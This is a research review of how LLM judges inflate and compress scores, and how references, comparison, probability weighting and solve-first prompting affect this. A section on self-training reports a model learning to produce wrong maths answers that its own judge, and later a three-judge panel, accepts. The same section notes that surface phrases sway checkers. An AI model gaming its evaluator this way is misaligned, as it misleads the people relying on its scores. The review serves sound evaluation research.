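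If the judge favours only one of the two reports, the bias doesn't cancel at all. In the table, one extra point for the target puts it ahead of a better reference. The judge could also favour the reference. The judge in RACE was Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the references came from a system built on the same model. If the judge preferred that system's style, *R* would be too high and every other system would score too low. Gemini Deep Research would lose much less, because the same preference would also raise its *T*.

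The ratio also can't show a difference in quality that is missing from the judge's scores. If the judge gives both reports the maximum score, the ratio is 0.5 however much they differ. RACE depends on the judge reading the two reports side by side and giving them different scores when their quality differs.

Even when it works, the final score only compares one report with another. Two mediocre reports that each total 5 produce the same 0.5 as two excellent ones that each total 9. Du and colleagues therefore tell readers to look at rankings and proportional differences instead of absolute values. Subtracting a human score out of 10 from a RACE score wouldn't measure inflation, so the method avoids the problem of scores being too high overall without measuring it.

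### Ranking long texts with and without a reference

To see which parts of RACE mattered, Du and colleagues had experts score four systems' reports on each of the 50 Chinese tasks, with three experts per task. The four reports on each task make six pairs, for a total of 300 pairs across the 50 tasks. The researchers counted how often each scoring method gave a higher score to the report the experts preferred.

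| Scoring method | Agreement with experts |
|---|---|
| One overall score, with no criteria and no reference | 58.89% |
| Task-specific criteria, no reference | 66.56% |
| Fixed criteria with a reference | 68.33% |
| Full RACE | 71.33% |
| Experts with one another | 68.44% |

The reference raised agreement by 4.8 percentage points, a useful but modest gain. It is smaller than the 7.7-point difference between using task-specific criteria and asking only for an overall score. Swapping the order of the target and the reference lowered agreement to 69.56%, an effect more than a third as large as that of adding the reference. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge, with the reference still included, lowered agreement to 68.11%.

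Removing the reference also meant that the judge scored each report alone instead of comparing two in one prompt. Some of the gain may therefore come from having any second report to compare with, whatever its quality. Du and colleagues didn't try a mediocre reference, which would have helped to separate the effect of the reference's quality from the effect of having a comparison.

Full RACE agreed with the experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. This doesn't show that it is a better judge than an expert, because Du and colleagues define the experts' preference as the one implied by their average scores, and an average of three opinions varies less than a single opinion.

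*RAVEL* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect on writing tasks. The researchers collected professional texts such as fiction, essays, reports and contracts, and derived from each one an instruction that could have produced it. Models then had to write a whole text from the instruction, expand an outline, fill in a missing passage, or revise a draft. The professional text served as the reference, but in 10.5% of cases the researchers replaced it with a model's version that had beaten it in a blind comparison.

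The check of the judge, GPT-5.2, used 50 instructions for each task and texts from nine models. Thirty-six people with a background in writing rated the texts from 1 to 5. The table shows how often the judge and the raters preferred the same text in a pair, first with the full prompt and then with one part missing.

| Judge's prompt | Fill in a passage | Expand an outline | Revise a draft | Write a whole text |
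|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 88% | 88% | 90% | 92% |
| No rubric | 76% | 78% | 74% | 72% |
| No traits | 78% | 82% | 78% | 76% |
| No reference | 72% | 64% | 64% | 56% |

Removing the reference lowered agreement the most on every task. For whole texts, agreement fell from 92% to 56%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Every figure is an even number, so each task may have had only 50 pairs, but even then a 36-point fall would be hard to explain by chance. The fall was smallest for the missing passages, where the judge could still check whether a passage fitted the text around it. An instruction to write a whole text gives the judge much less to check against.

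There are two likely reasons why the reference mattered more here than in *DeepResearch Bench*. First, Feng and colleagues derived each instruction from its reference, so the two match unusually closely. A reference written afterwards for an existing task might help less. Second, their judge started from lower agreement with people, at 56% on whole texts without a reference, compared with 66.56% for the RACE judge, which used criteria written for each task. Detailed criteria may provide some of the same help as a reference.

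Giving the judge more than one reference may help further. *MORQA* (2025), a benchmark of open-ended medical questions, gave LLM judges up to three answers by experts. Using several answers instead of one generally raised the correlation with human ratings by 5 to 10 percentage points, though not consistently on a set of dermatology questions where the experts' answers varied.

All of these results concern ranking, so the drop from 92% to 56% could have occurred whether the judge's average score rose, fell or stayed the same.

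### Literature surveys and the missing measurement

In *SurveyEval*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark covering AI-written academic literature surveys on 38 topics. They say that a judge with only a rubric "often exhibits leniency and score saturation", meaning that it gives high marks to very different surveys. They therefore show the judge a human-written survey on the same topic. They argue that this concrete expert example makes the judge less likely to overrate vague or shallow text, and more sensitive to the quality of the argument and the evidence.

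This is plausible, and it matches what Du and colleagues saw in their preliminary experiments. But Zhao and colleagues didn't score the same surveys without the human reference, and they report no human ratings. Their results also give some reason to doubt that a reference always prevents saturation. With the human survey in the prompt, the two best systems still averaged between 4.94 and 5.00 out of 5 for relevance. The same judge gave much lower scores for originality, with no system averaging above 3.66. The best surveys may really have been almost perfectly relevant, but we can't tell without human scores.

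The judge also didn't always give high marks when it had no reference. Zhao and colleagues graded the surveys' outlines against written principles alone, because they thought comparison with a human outline would be too rigid. The systems' average scores ranged from 1.70 to 7.28 out of 10 for the scholarly value of the content, but most systems scored between 8.4 and 9.0 for how descriptive the section titles were. Whether a judge's scores cluster near the top seems to depend on what it is assessing as well as on the reference.

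Measuring a judge's inflation on long machine-written texts both with and without a human expert's reference would settle the question, but no study appears to have done so. Habibullah and colleagues made that comparison for student code. Feng and colleagues had long texts, human ratings and mostly human-written references, but reported only how often the judge and the raters preferred the same text.

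The exam results make it likely that a reference would also lower the scores of long texts, but they are a poor guide to how much. An exam question often has one right answer, which the reference contains, whereas a research report can be good in many ways. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) found that a reference can do harm when it is only one of many acceptable outputs. A judge might then mark a report down for differing from the reference, even if the report is no worse.

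## Why do scores crowd near the top when a text is graded alone?

Rubrics describe their levels with words like "good", which don't correspond to fixed points on a scale. A ten-point rubric might call a 7 "strong", an 8 "very good" and a 9 "excellent". A teacher marking thirty essays soon works out what these words should mean, because the best essay shows roughly what "excellent" looks like and the rest can be placed below it. An LLM judge usually grades each text in a fresh conversation, with no other texts for comparison. If a text is fluent and on topic, several of the upper levels fit it about equally well. The judge may then fall back on a habitual high mark, such as an 8, for texts of quite different quality.

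Judges often give tied scores when they grade texts separately, and they order the same texts better when they see them together, as we would expect if this account is right. The missing comparison may not be the whole cause, though, because the scale also affects scores, and some judges' scores crowd near the middle rather than the top.

### Twelve judges and 5,000 prompts

In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) used a rubric with the words quoted above to test twelve judge models, including three trained specifically for judging. They drew 5,000 prompts from a public collection that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, based on GPT-4's ratings. The judges saw one response at a time, without a reference. They wrote feedback and then a score from 1 to 5 or from 1 to 10, and the researchers collected ten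 scores per response.

Preferred responses often averaged above 8 out of 10, and some judges, including Qwen2.5 70B, gave even the rejected responses averages between 7 and 8. These averages may be inflated, but they don't prove inflation, because a rejected response is only the worse of two and may still be decent, and no human scored these responses. The rubric also describes every level from 6 upwards as some kind of good response, so a judge that followed it literally would rarely give a competent answer less than 6. People use the upper half of the scale too. On FLASK, a set of 2,001 chatbot responses that the researchers used in a later test, human ratings averaged 3.81 out of 5 and GPT-4's averaged 3.62.

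The ties are better evidence of crowding. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response strictly higher in 50.1% of cases. Counting ties as correct raises this to 92.6%, so 42.5% of cases were ties. The table shows this breakdown for three of the judges.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred response higher | Tie | Rejected response higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
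| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–5 | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 1–10 | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

Llama seldom put the two responses in the wrong order. Its main failing was giving them the same score, and a longer scale helped with that. InternLM also produced far fewer ties on the longer scale, but the pairs that it now separated came out wrong as often as right. Its ties had been hiding the fact that it could hardly tell the responses apart. (The ten-point prompt printed in the paper asks for a number between 1 and 5 although its rubric runs to 10. The judges evidently used the longer scale, but if the same slip was in the prompt they saw, it may have added some noise.)

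The scores also varied when a judge graded the same response repeatedly. The most consistent judges gave a response its most frequent score in only 70% to 80% of the ten attempts, and the least consistent did so in 40% to 50%. When most scores fall between 7 and 9, a one-point change can reverse the order of two responses.

Girrbach and colleagues say scores crowd near the top because most responses seem strong when there is no reference to compare them with. This is their interpretation, which they didn't test by giving the same judges a reference. Li and colleagues' study of small prompt changes offers some support. DeepSeek-V3 gave more than half of the FLASK responses a 5 without a reference, but gave fewer 5s when it was shown a reference answer worth full marks. When the reference was instead labelled 1, 2, 3 or 4, DeepSeek-V3 and two Qwen judges tended to give scores close to that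 number, which suggests they weren't applying a fixed standard for each score.

### Research reports that score 80 or 85

Scores for long reports show the same crowding. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) assembled 160 pairs of research reports, 138 sets of three and 33 sets of four for *DeepResearch RewardBench*. The reports in each group answer the same question and are similar in length. Several LLMs judged the reports in each group together and also scored each report separately.

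Judging the reports together was more accurate than scoring them separately, by an average of 24.8 percentage points on pairs, 26.0 on sets of three and 28.4 on sets of four. When DeepSeek-V3 scored reports separately, its accuracy was 50.6% on pairs and 16.6% on sets of four. The separate scores clustered on a few whole numbers, most often 80 and 85, on a scale that runs to about 100.

This benchmark, like LongJudgeBench, counts a tie as an error, so an accuracy of about 50% on pairs doesn't necessarily mean the judge was guessing. The paper doesn't report how many errors were ties. Qwen3-Instruct was 52.5% accurate when it graded the two reports separately and 81.25% accurate when it compared them directly. If all its errors in separate grading had been ties, settling them by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to about 76%. Ties could therefore explain most of the gap, but not all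 of it.

The gap might be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers left out pairs with large differences in quality, and close pairs are more likely to tie. The labels also came partly from other LLM judges. For some reports, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the initial scores with RACE, which compares two reports side by side, so those labels may favour judges that do the same. For the others, o3-mini checked reports against a list of points written by experts. Three annotators with doctoral training then ranked the reports, and the researchers discarded cases on which the three couldn't agree. The annotators' agreement was 63% at first and about 85% after discussion.

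Even so, the gain from comparison is far larger than the 4.8 points that a reference report added in RACE, where the judge also had detailed criteria for every task, unlike the judges in *DeepResearch RewardBench*. Liu and colleagues argue that separate scoring can work only with very detailed rubrics whose items a judge can verify, which would give the scale some of the fixed points it lacks. However, changing the order of the compared reports moved the judges' accuracy by as much as 7 points.

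### Reading a score from token probabilities

Texts with tied scores can still differ in the probabilities the model assigned to each score. An LLM writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the prompt asks only for a number, the probabilities of the number tokens show how likely the model is to give each score. Normally a program takes the most probable number, or samples one according to the probabilities, and discards the rest.

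Suppose a judge assigns these probabilities to two texts:

| | 7 | 8 | 9 | Most probable score | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 8 | 8.20 |
| Text B | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 8 | 7.75 |

Both texts get an 8 if the program takes the most probable number. If it draws a number at random for each text, A scores higher in 48% of cases, the two tie in about 40%, and B scores higher in about 12%. The probability-weighted score, used in G-Eval, uses all the probabilities. For text A this is 7 × 0.10 + 8 × 0.60 + 9 × 0.30 = 8.20. This method always scores A above B and gives the same result on every run.

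Girrbach and colleagues tested this score and two others also derived from the model's internal workings. For one of these, they asked the model whether the response was good, instead of asking for a number, and used the probability that it would answer "yes" as the score. Two responses that would both get a "yes" can then score 0.97 and 0.91.

The other uses a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the model's activations (the internal numbers from which it computes its next token). The probe learns its weights from responses labelled good or bad, and the judge model doesn't change. The labels can be crude, since probes did about as well on pairs when "good" just meant that a strong model had written the response and "bad" that a weak one had.

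The researchers compared the methods on ten collections of response pairs, where people or GPT-4 had usually chosen the better response. The table gives the average accuracy, with ties between written scores settled by a coin toss. The researchers trained probes for only three of the judges.

| Judge | Written score, 1–10 | Weighted score | Probability of "yes" | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
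| Selene-1 70B | 78% | 82% | 74% | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 75% | – |
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 76% | 80% |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 78% | 78% |
| Qwen3 32B | 75% | 57% | 80% | – |
| Prometheus 7B | 66% | Failed | 7% | 73% |

Weighting helped the first three judges and hurt the Qwen judges, because the probabilities the Qwen judges gave each number were a poor guide to quality. Asking for a "yes" worked better for Qwen. Prometheus, a model trained for judging, didn't follow either of the new prompts, and only the probe got useful scores from it. Some of these differences may come from the prompts, since the one for the weighted score asked for a bare number from a "strict evaluator" while the ordinary one asked for feedback first.

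The gains were larger when there were more texts to rank. When Llama scored 22 responses to the same prompt, the correlation between its ranking and GPT-5-mini's rose from 0.30 with written scores to 0.45 with weighted scores.

These methods improve the order of the texts, but they don't make the individual scores more accurate. In tests, Llama's weighted scores correlated with individual ratings about as well as its written scores did (0.60 and 0.61). The "yes" probabilities correlated less well, mostly because they clustered near 0 and 1. Weighted scores can also remain bunched, as they did for Llama and Selene. If text A deserved a 6 and text B a 4, scores of 8.20 and 7.75 would put them in the right order but still be far too high, and lowering them to the right level would require human ratings.

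### Does the judge favour a number or a verdict?

A judge that habitually gives 4 out of 5 may tend to rate texts as good, or it may tend to output the digit 4 whatever it means. Reversing the scale, so that 1 means excellent and 5 means very poor, can separate these possibilities. The judge should switch from 4 to 2 if it rates the text as good, but it will still output 4, which now means poor, if its habit is tied to the digit.

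Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tried this with seven judges on five benchmarks. They converted the reversed scores back to the normal scale by subtracting them from 6 (or from 11 on a ten-point scale) and counted how often a judge gave the same verdict both ways. Since judges don't always repeat themselves even when nothing changes, the researchers also ran the normal rubric twice. The measure of what they call scale-direction bias is the difference:

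bias = agreement between two normal runs − agreement between a normal and a reversed run

On news summaries, Gemma-4-31B repeated its own score 97.7% of the time under the normal rubric but only 80.8% of the time under the reversed one, a bias of 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 matched its original scores about as often as Gemma under the reversed rubric (81.9%), but its bias was only about 4 points because it was less consistent under the normal rubric (86.2%). The bias was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, and it reached 33 percentage points for Gemma on a ten-point scale.

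The digits therefore matter, but Gemma and GPT-5.4 reached the same verdict on about four in five summaries when the numbers were reversed, so they were mostly following the words. Kim and colleagues report agreement but not average scores, so we can't tell whether the reversal made the judges harsher. The effect also isn't specific to reference-free grading, because the prompts for two of the five benchmarks included references.

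The bias also varied by criterion. For six of the seven judges, it was smallest when they graded a summary's consistency with its source article, and largest when they graded coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges rely less on the numbers when they can check a text against something external, and more when they have to make up their own standard. This explanation matches the account of habitual marks but doesn't fit every result. On another benchmark, safety was among the most affected criteria, although its requirements are fairly explicit.

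Averaging a normal and a reversed score brought judges closer to human ratings in 13 of 14 cases. Much of this improvement may come from scoring twice, because in a separate check on four of the judges, averaging the two directions had no clear advantage over averaging two runs in the same direction.

When Li and colleagues replaced the digits with letter grades or Roman numerals, many individual scores changed, but the overall distribution stayed much the same for every judge except the smallest, Qwen3-8B. GPT-4o and Mistral favoured the second-highest mark, while DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B favoured the highest. Because these preferences persisted when "4" became "B", they are probably for the verdict rather than the symbol that represents it.

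*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, 2026) measured number preferences directly by asking five small open models to pick random numbers. An unbiased model would give every number the same probability. Llama and Prometheus favoured the highest number available, Qwen and Mistral favoured 1, and Gemma favoured both ends of the range. These preferences changed considerably when the prompt also described a grading task.

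The researchers then adjusted each model's token probabilities to offset its preferences for certain numbers. For the coherence of news summaries, using preferences measured with the task description, the average squared error fell from 2.15 to 1.02, so number preferences do seem to distort some scores. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, the error barely fell, from 1.75 to 1.69. Four of the five models gave most of those responses a 3 on a scale from 0 to 4, even though they did not tend to pick 3 at random. The rubric is a better explanation, because it describes a 3 as a response that successfully addresses the prompt but could be slightly more comprehensive, which is true of almost any decent answer. A 4 has to be perfect.

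### Judges that crowd towards the middle

Human raters gave those helpfulness responses a 4 more often than any other score, so a judge that kept giving a 3 was marking many of them too low.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* found that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet tended to give scores closer to the middle of the scale than people did. The models scored 597 drawings of clocks, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment, from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). There were about 100 drawings for each human score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that people had scored 0. Of the drawings that people had scored 5, it gave 60 a 4 and 22 a 5. It also gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4, so it wasn't simply avoiding the top mark.

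The study used drawings, so the result may not carry over to text. It cites earlier work on text judges, including experiments by Li and colleagues in which the judges tended to give scores of 4 and 5.

A simple model can account for crowding at the top and in the middle. Suppose a judge's score *J* is a compromise between the score a text deserves, *H*, and the judge's habitual mark, *h*, where *w* is the weight of the habit:

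*J* = (1 − *w*) × *H* + *w* × *h*

The average inflation is then *w* × (*h* − average *H*). With a habitual mark of 4 and a weight of 0.5, a text that deserves a 2 gets a 3, one that deserves a 4 gets a 4, and one that deserves a 5 gets a 4.5. The habit raises the scores of texts that deserve less than a 4 and lowers the scores of those that deserve more. Real judges are less regular, but the Arabic study discussed earlier described much the same pattern.

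*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* tested whether examples of each mark would stop scores from crowding near the top, by showing GPT-5 thirty scored drawings, five for each mark. With the examples, GPT-5 scored 52% of the top drawings correctly, up from 22%, but only 41% of the worst drawings, up from 35%. Thirty scored examples are a much fuller guide to a scale than a single reference, so at least for these drawings, the lack of a comparison was only part of the problem.

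## Why does a judge accept text that only looks right?

A reference gives the judge something to compare a text with, and also information it may lack. One question in *No Free Labels* asks how a business owner should record a two-year telephone lease in her 2023 accounts. The lease starts on 1 April 2023, and she pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. The expert's answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the nine months to December cost $7,875, of which she still owes $4,875. A wrong answer that put the cost at $3,000, the amount she had paid, would read just as smoothly.

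Without an expert's answer to compare the figures against, a judge has to apply the accounting rule and do the calculation itself. If it doesn't, it can only grade how plausible the response looks, and language models' wrong responses often look plausible.

### Questions the judge can't answer

*No Free Labels*, posted in 2025 and revised in April 2026, tests whether judges can recognise correct answers to questions they get wrong themselves. Financial analysts wrote 160 questions with reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, and six models answered all 200, giving 1,200 responses. Each response received three human grades, mostly from the analysts, who marked it incorrect if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict.

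Five of the six models then judged the responses as correct or incorrect. They did this with no reference, with an answer the judge had written, and with the human-written answer. Since the judges had also answered the questions, the researchers could separate the questions each judge got right from those it got wrong. The table gives agreement with the human graders as Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

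| Judge | Got it right: no reference | Own answer | Human answer | Got it wrong: no reference | Own answer | Human answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

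Without a reference, four of the five judges agreed with the experts far less on questions the judges themselves had answered incorrectly, and Phi-4 did barely better than chance. Even on questions they had answered correctly, agreement was only moderate, though it was higher when the judges compared a correct response with an incorrect one. In that test, GPT-4o's agreement with the experts was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.30 on the others.

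The questions that a model gets wrong are probably not just harder to grade, because the human answers raised GPT-4o's agreement from 0.16 to 0.81 on the same questions. Part of that rise comes from the study's design. The human graders were told to grade by the same reference answers, so a judge that follows the reference will tend to agree with them even where the reference is wrong. The analysts had checked the references carefully, so this probably accounts for little of the gain.

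A judge's own answer was a poor substitute for a human reference. When GPT-4o got a question wrong, its reference contained the same mistake, which lowered its agreement in comparative judging to 0.16, below the 0.30 it reached with no reference. A strong model's answers also need checking before use. The researchers found that 15 of the 40 maths and reasoning references GPT-4 wrote for MT-Bench were wrong or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

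A good reference could make up for a weaker judge. Qwen 2.5 7B, which answered 46% of the finance questions correctly, reached an agreement of 0.63 over all the questions when it had human references. GPT-4o answered 68% correctly but reached only 0.47 with no reference and 0.52 with its own answers as references. On questions that GPT-4o had got right, its answers worked almost as well as the experts' answers. Averaged over the five judges, agreement was 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, 0.69 with the experts' and 0.46 with no reference. When the researchers deliberately put a mistake in the references, agreement fell to 0.21.

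Kappa treats wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers as equally bad, so these figures show that the judges were unreliable, but not that they were generous. Human references reduced both kinds of error.

### Fourteen judges and 366 faulty programs

Testing whether judges are generous requires measuring the two errors separately. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues at the National University of Singapore did this in *Beyond Consensus* (2025), using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen models wrote feedback on every program, then each labelled all the feedback as valid or invalid. The judges saw the exercise, the student's program, the test results and the corrected program that came with the feedback, but no human-written feedback. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models.

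Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their overall accuracy still looked good because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. At that rate, 1,000 pieces of feedback would include 925 valid ones and 75 invalid ones. A judge that accepts 96% of the valid ones and catches 25% of the invalid ones would get about 907 right, an accuracy of 91%. A program that accepted everything would get 925 right, an accuracy of 92.5%.

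The small share of invalid feedback also hides the inflation. If *g* is the share of outputs that are valid, *a* the share of valid outputs that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of invalid outputs that it accepts, then:

pass rate = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *b*

The table applies this to a judge with *a* = 0.96 and *b* = 0.75, assuming both rates stay the same as the outputs get worse.

| Outputs that are really valid | Judge's pass rate | Inflation | Accuracy |
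|---|---|---|---|
| 92.5% | 94.4% | +1.9 points | 91% |
| 70% | 89.7% | +19.7 points | 75% |
| 50% | 85.5% | +35.5 points | 61% |
| 20% | 79.2% | +59.2 points | 39% |

A developer who tests this judge on a strong model will find almost no inflation, and will then be badly misled when the judge grades a weak one. This is another reason why judges' scores might exceed human scores by more on poor texts than on good ones, as they seemed to in the Arabic and Thai studies. A developer who knows *a* and *b* can also use the same equation to correct a pass rate.

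Some judges underestimated the pass rate instead. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8% of the valid feedback. By the same equation, it would report a pass rate of about 81% when the true figure is 92.5%. The largest error by any single judge was also an underestimate. That judge passed 75.2% of the feedback from Qwen Coder Plus, while the experts passed 92.8%.

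Jain and colleagues' prompt may have made the judges more accepting, because it included a worked example in which the feedback was labeled "valid". *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested how such examples affect a judge that grades answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples showed accepted answers, the judge's acceptance rate rose 20 to 30 percentage points above the human graders' rate. When an equal majority showed rejected answers, the judge's rate didn't fall below the human graders' rate. Jain and colleagues didn't vary their example, so its effect on their results is unknown.

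### Questions the judge could answer but doesn't

Ignorance can't explain every wrongly accepted answer, because judges also accept wrong answers to problems they can solve. The clearest case is in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, July 2026). Zhou had a small model, Qwen3-4B, train itself on school maths problems using its own verdicts. For each problem, the model wrote four answers and judged them without a reference. Training then made the answers it had accepted more likely and those it had rejected less likely. After two rounds, Zhou compared the verdicts with the paper's "hidden anchor", an exact check against known answers that the model never saw, either when writing or when judging.

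On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94 while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. The model had learned to write wrong answers that the judge would accept. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones, with everything else unchanged, the pass rate wasn't inflated in this way.

Training caused less than a third of the final 0.74 gap between the judge's pass rate and the model's true accuracy. Before training, the judge passed 72% of the answers when only 21% were right, and it accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Training raised the share of wrong answers it accepted to 91%. Accuracy was also low by design, since Zhou made the model answer without first working through the problem. When the model could reason, it started at 84% accuracy on a related set of problems, and the gap after training was only 0.09. The gap can't be larger than the share of answers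 that are wrong, so a gap of 0.74 is possible only when at least 74% of answers are wrong.

The same model solved 93% of the test problems on its own. Its grading prompt told it to "solve the problem independently", but the high acceptance rate suggests that it seldom did so properly. On a sample of 128 problems, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers when given a stronger instruction to recompute the answer and reject the submitted one if uncertain. When Zhou then required it to write down its own answer before comparing the two, and to accept only a match, it accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers.

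Some of this improvement may come from a higher token limit. The ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while in a second set of experiments the model that solved the problems first could write 2,048. Zhou's explanation is that seeing an answer biases the judge towards it, so even the judge's own calculation tends to reach that answer.

Having a judge solve a problem before it grades answers helps only if the judge can solve the problem. In a coding test, a judge with 1.7 billion parameters overestimated the programs it chose even more when it had to commit to a solution first, because most of its solutions were wrong. The same step made a judge with 8 billion parameters more accurate. *No Free Labels* found the same limit when it gave judges their own answers as references.

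If a judge doesn't check an answer, the wording of its prompt may determine its verdict. In Zhou's coding test, Llama 3.1 8B distinguished poorly between correct and wrong programs under both a strict prompt and a more balanced one. Under the strict prompt, it rejected all the wrong programs but accepted only 10% of the correct ones. Under the more balanced prompt, it accepted 97% of the correct programs and 92% of the wrong ones.

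Superficial features can be enough to make a judge accept a wrong answer. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic checkers, reports that adding a single symbol or a stock phrase for opening an argument raised the share of wrong answers accepted to 80.6% for Llama 3 70B, but only to 14.6% for GPT-4o. The review concludes that LLM checkers lean towards accepting answers. AceMath-7B-RM was an exception, and in one test it accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of correct ones.

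### Why three judges accept the same errors

Zhou also had judges from three model families grade the answers, and counted an answer as accepted only if all three judges accepted it. After the self-training, the panel still accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers across three training runs, with a low of 55%.

The panel did badly mainly because two of its members rejected almost nothing. Qwen accepted 90.6% of the wrong answers and Gemma 91.8%, so the only real obstacle was Llama, which accepted 56.8%. Had the three judges made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted a wrong answer in this share of cases:

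0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47

The actual figure was higher because the judges tended to accept the same wrong answers. As an invented example, suppose half of all wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the others. Each judge then accepts 50% of wrong answers overall. If their errors were independent, all three would accept the same wrong answer only 12.5% of the time. Here they do so about 36% of the time, because most of their errors are on the convincing answers.

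Training with the panel taught the model to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%. A larger Qwen judge that had played no part in the training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

Jain and colleagues used a panel of fourteen judges to assess feedback that had not been optimized for the judges' approval, yet more than a quarter of the invalid feedback was accepted by all fourteen. A majority vote caught only 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges voted against it raised this to 31%, and the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

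### From checkable answers to long reports

Unlike a maths answer, which is right or wrong, a long report makes many claims and may be mostly right. A judge that misses most errors would probably still inflate the report's score. Suppose it notices a quarter of all factual errors. It finds three of the twelve errors in one report and one of the four in another. Both reports seem better than they are, and the apparent difference between them shrinks from eight errors to two, so missing errors causes both score inflation and score compression.

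Omissions are even harder to notice, because the text may read well without the missing argument. That would be consistent with the wide gaps for depth and breadth in Huang and colleagues' study.

Long texts by language models can look sounder than they are. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote legal judgments for the exam that qualifies members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears procurement disputes. GPT-4.1's style was almost indistinguishable from a professional's. But none of the models produced a judgment that was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, and some cited statutes that don't exist.

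*Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (Song, Zheng and Xu, 2026) describes LLM judges that missed a fatal flaw in a longer text. A model had written an investor pitch for a Chinese company selling tutoring to schoolchildren, but China had banned for-profit tutoring of this kind in 2021. Claude 4.5 Opus gave the pitch 9.3 out of 10 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it 9.9, with praise for its formatting and financial projections.

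The judges could apparently recall the ban. Song and colleagues had them write down their knowledge of the subject before drawing up a rubric and grading the text. Claude then cited the ban and lowered its score to 6.5, and GPT-5.1 gave 3.7, but Gemini stayed at 9.9. The procedure adapts the idea behind Zhou's method, in which the judge answers first, to a task with no single answer. This is one example chosen to illustrate the problem, and the procedure's effect depends on the judge.

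The new procedure lowered the average correlation between judges from 0.64 to 0.43 on texts that DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 100 tasks. Song and colleagues conclude that the judges had agreed because they rewarded the same surface features. Another explanation is that each judge now wrote its own rubric, and judges with different rubrics will disagree more. The researchers' tests partly support this explanation, since giving the judges the same rubric headings restored much of the agreement. Without human scores, the lower agreement doesn't show that the judges became more accurate.

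A judge can sometimes check the claims in a long text against source material, which it can't do with maths answers. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), judges needed the patient records to detect errors hidden in an AI agent's final answers. But a judge can't use source material to decide whether an argument is deep enough.

A direct test would insert known errors into long texts and measure how far the judge's score falls. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers, but it tests whether models can find an error when told to look for one, which is easier than noticing it unprompted while grading a whole paper. The results on checkable answers make it likely that judges overlook errors in long reports, but we won't know how many points this adds to the score until someone measures the fall.

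### Does training for agreeableness make judges generous?

Developers train chatbots partly on human approval, and chatbots tend to flatter and agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. The same training may also make them generous graders. Jain and colleagues call the pattern they found in judges' verdicts "agreeableness bias", but they didn't test what causes it.

A direct test would have versions of one model from successive stages of its training score the same texts, then compare their scores with human scores. No published study appears to have done this with long text, so the evidence is indirect.

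*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) traced sycophancy through the training of three open models, which learned first to predict text, then from example conversations, and finally from preferences between responses. On each of three benchmarks, the models showed at least 92% as much sycophancy before the preference stage as after it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons. So if sycophancy does make judges generous, training on human preferences may not be the main cause. But the benchmarks measured whether a model gives in to a user or flatters one, whereas a judge usually grades a text by someone outside the conversation.

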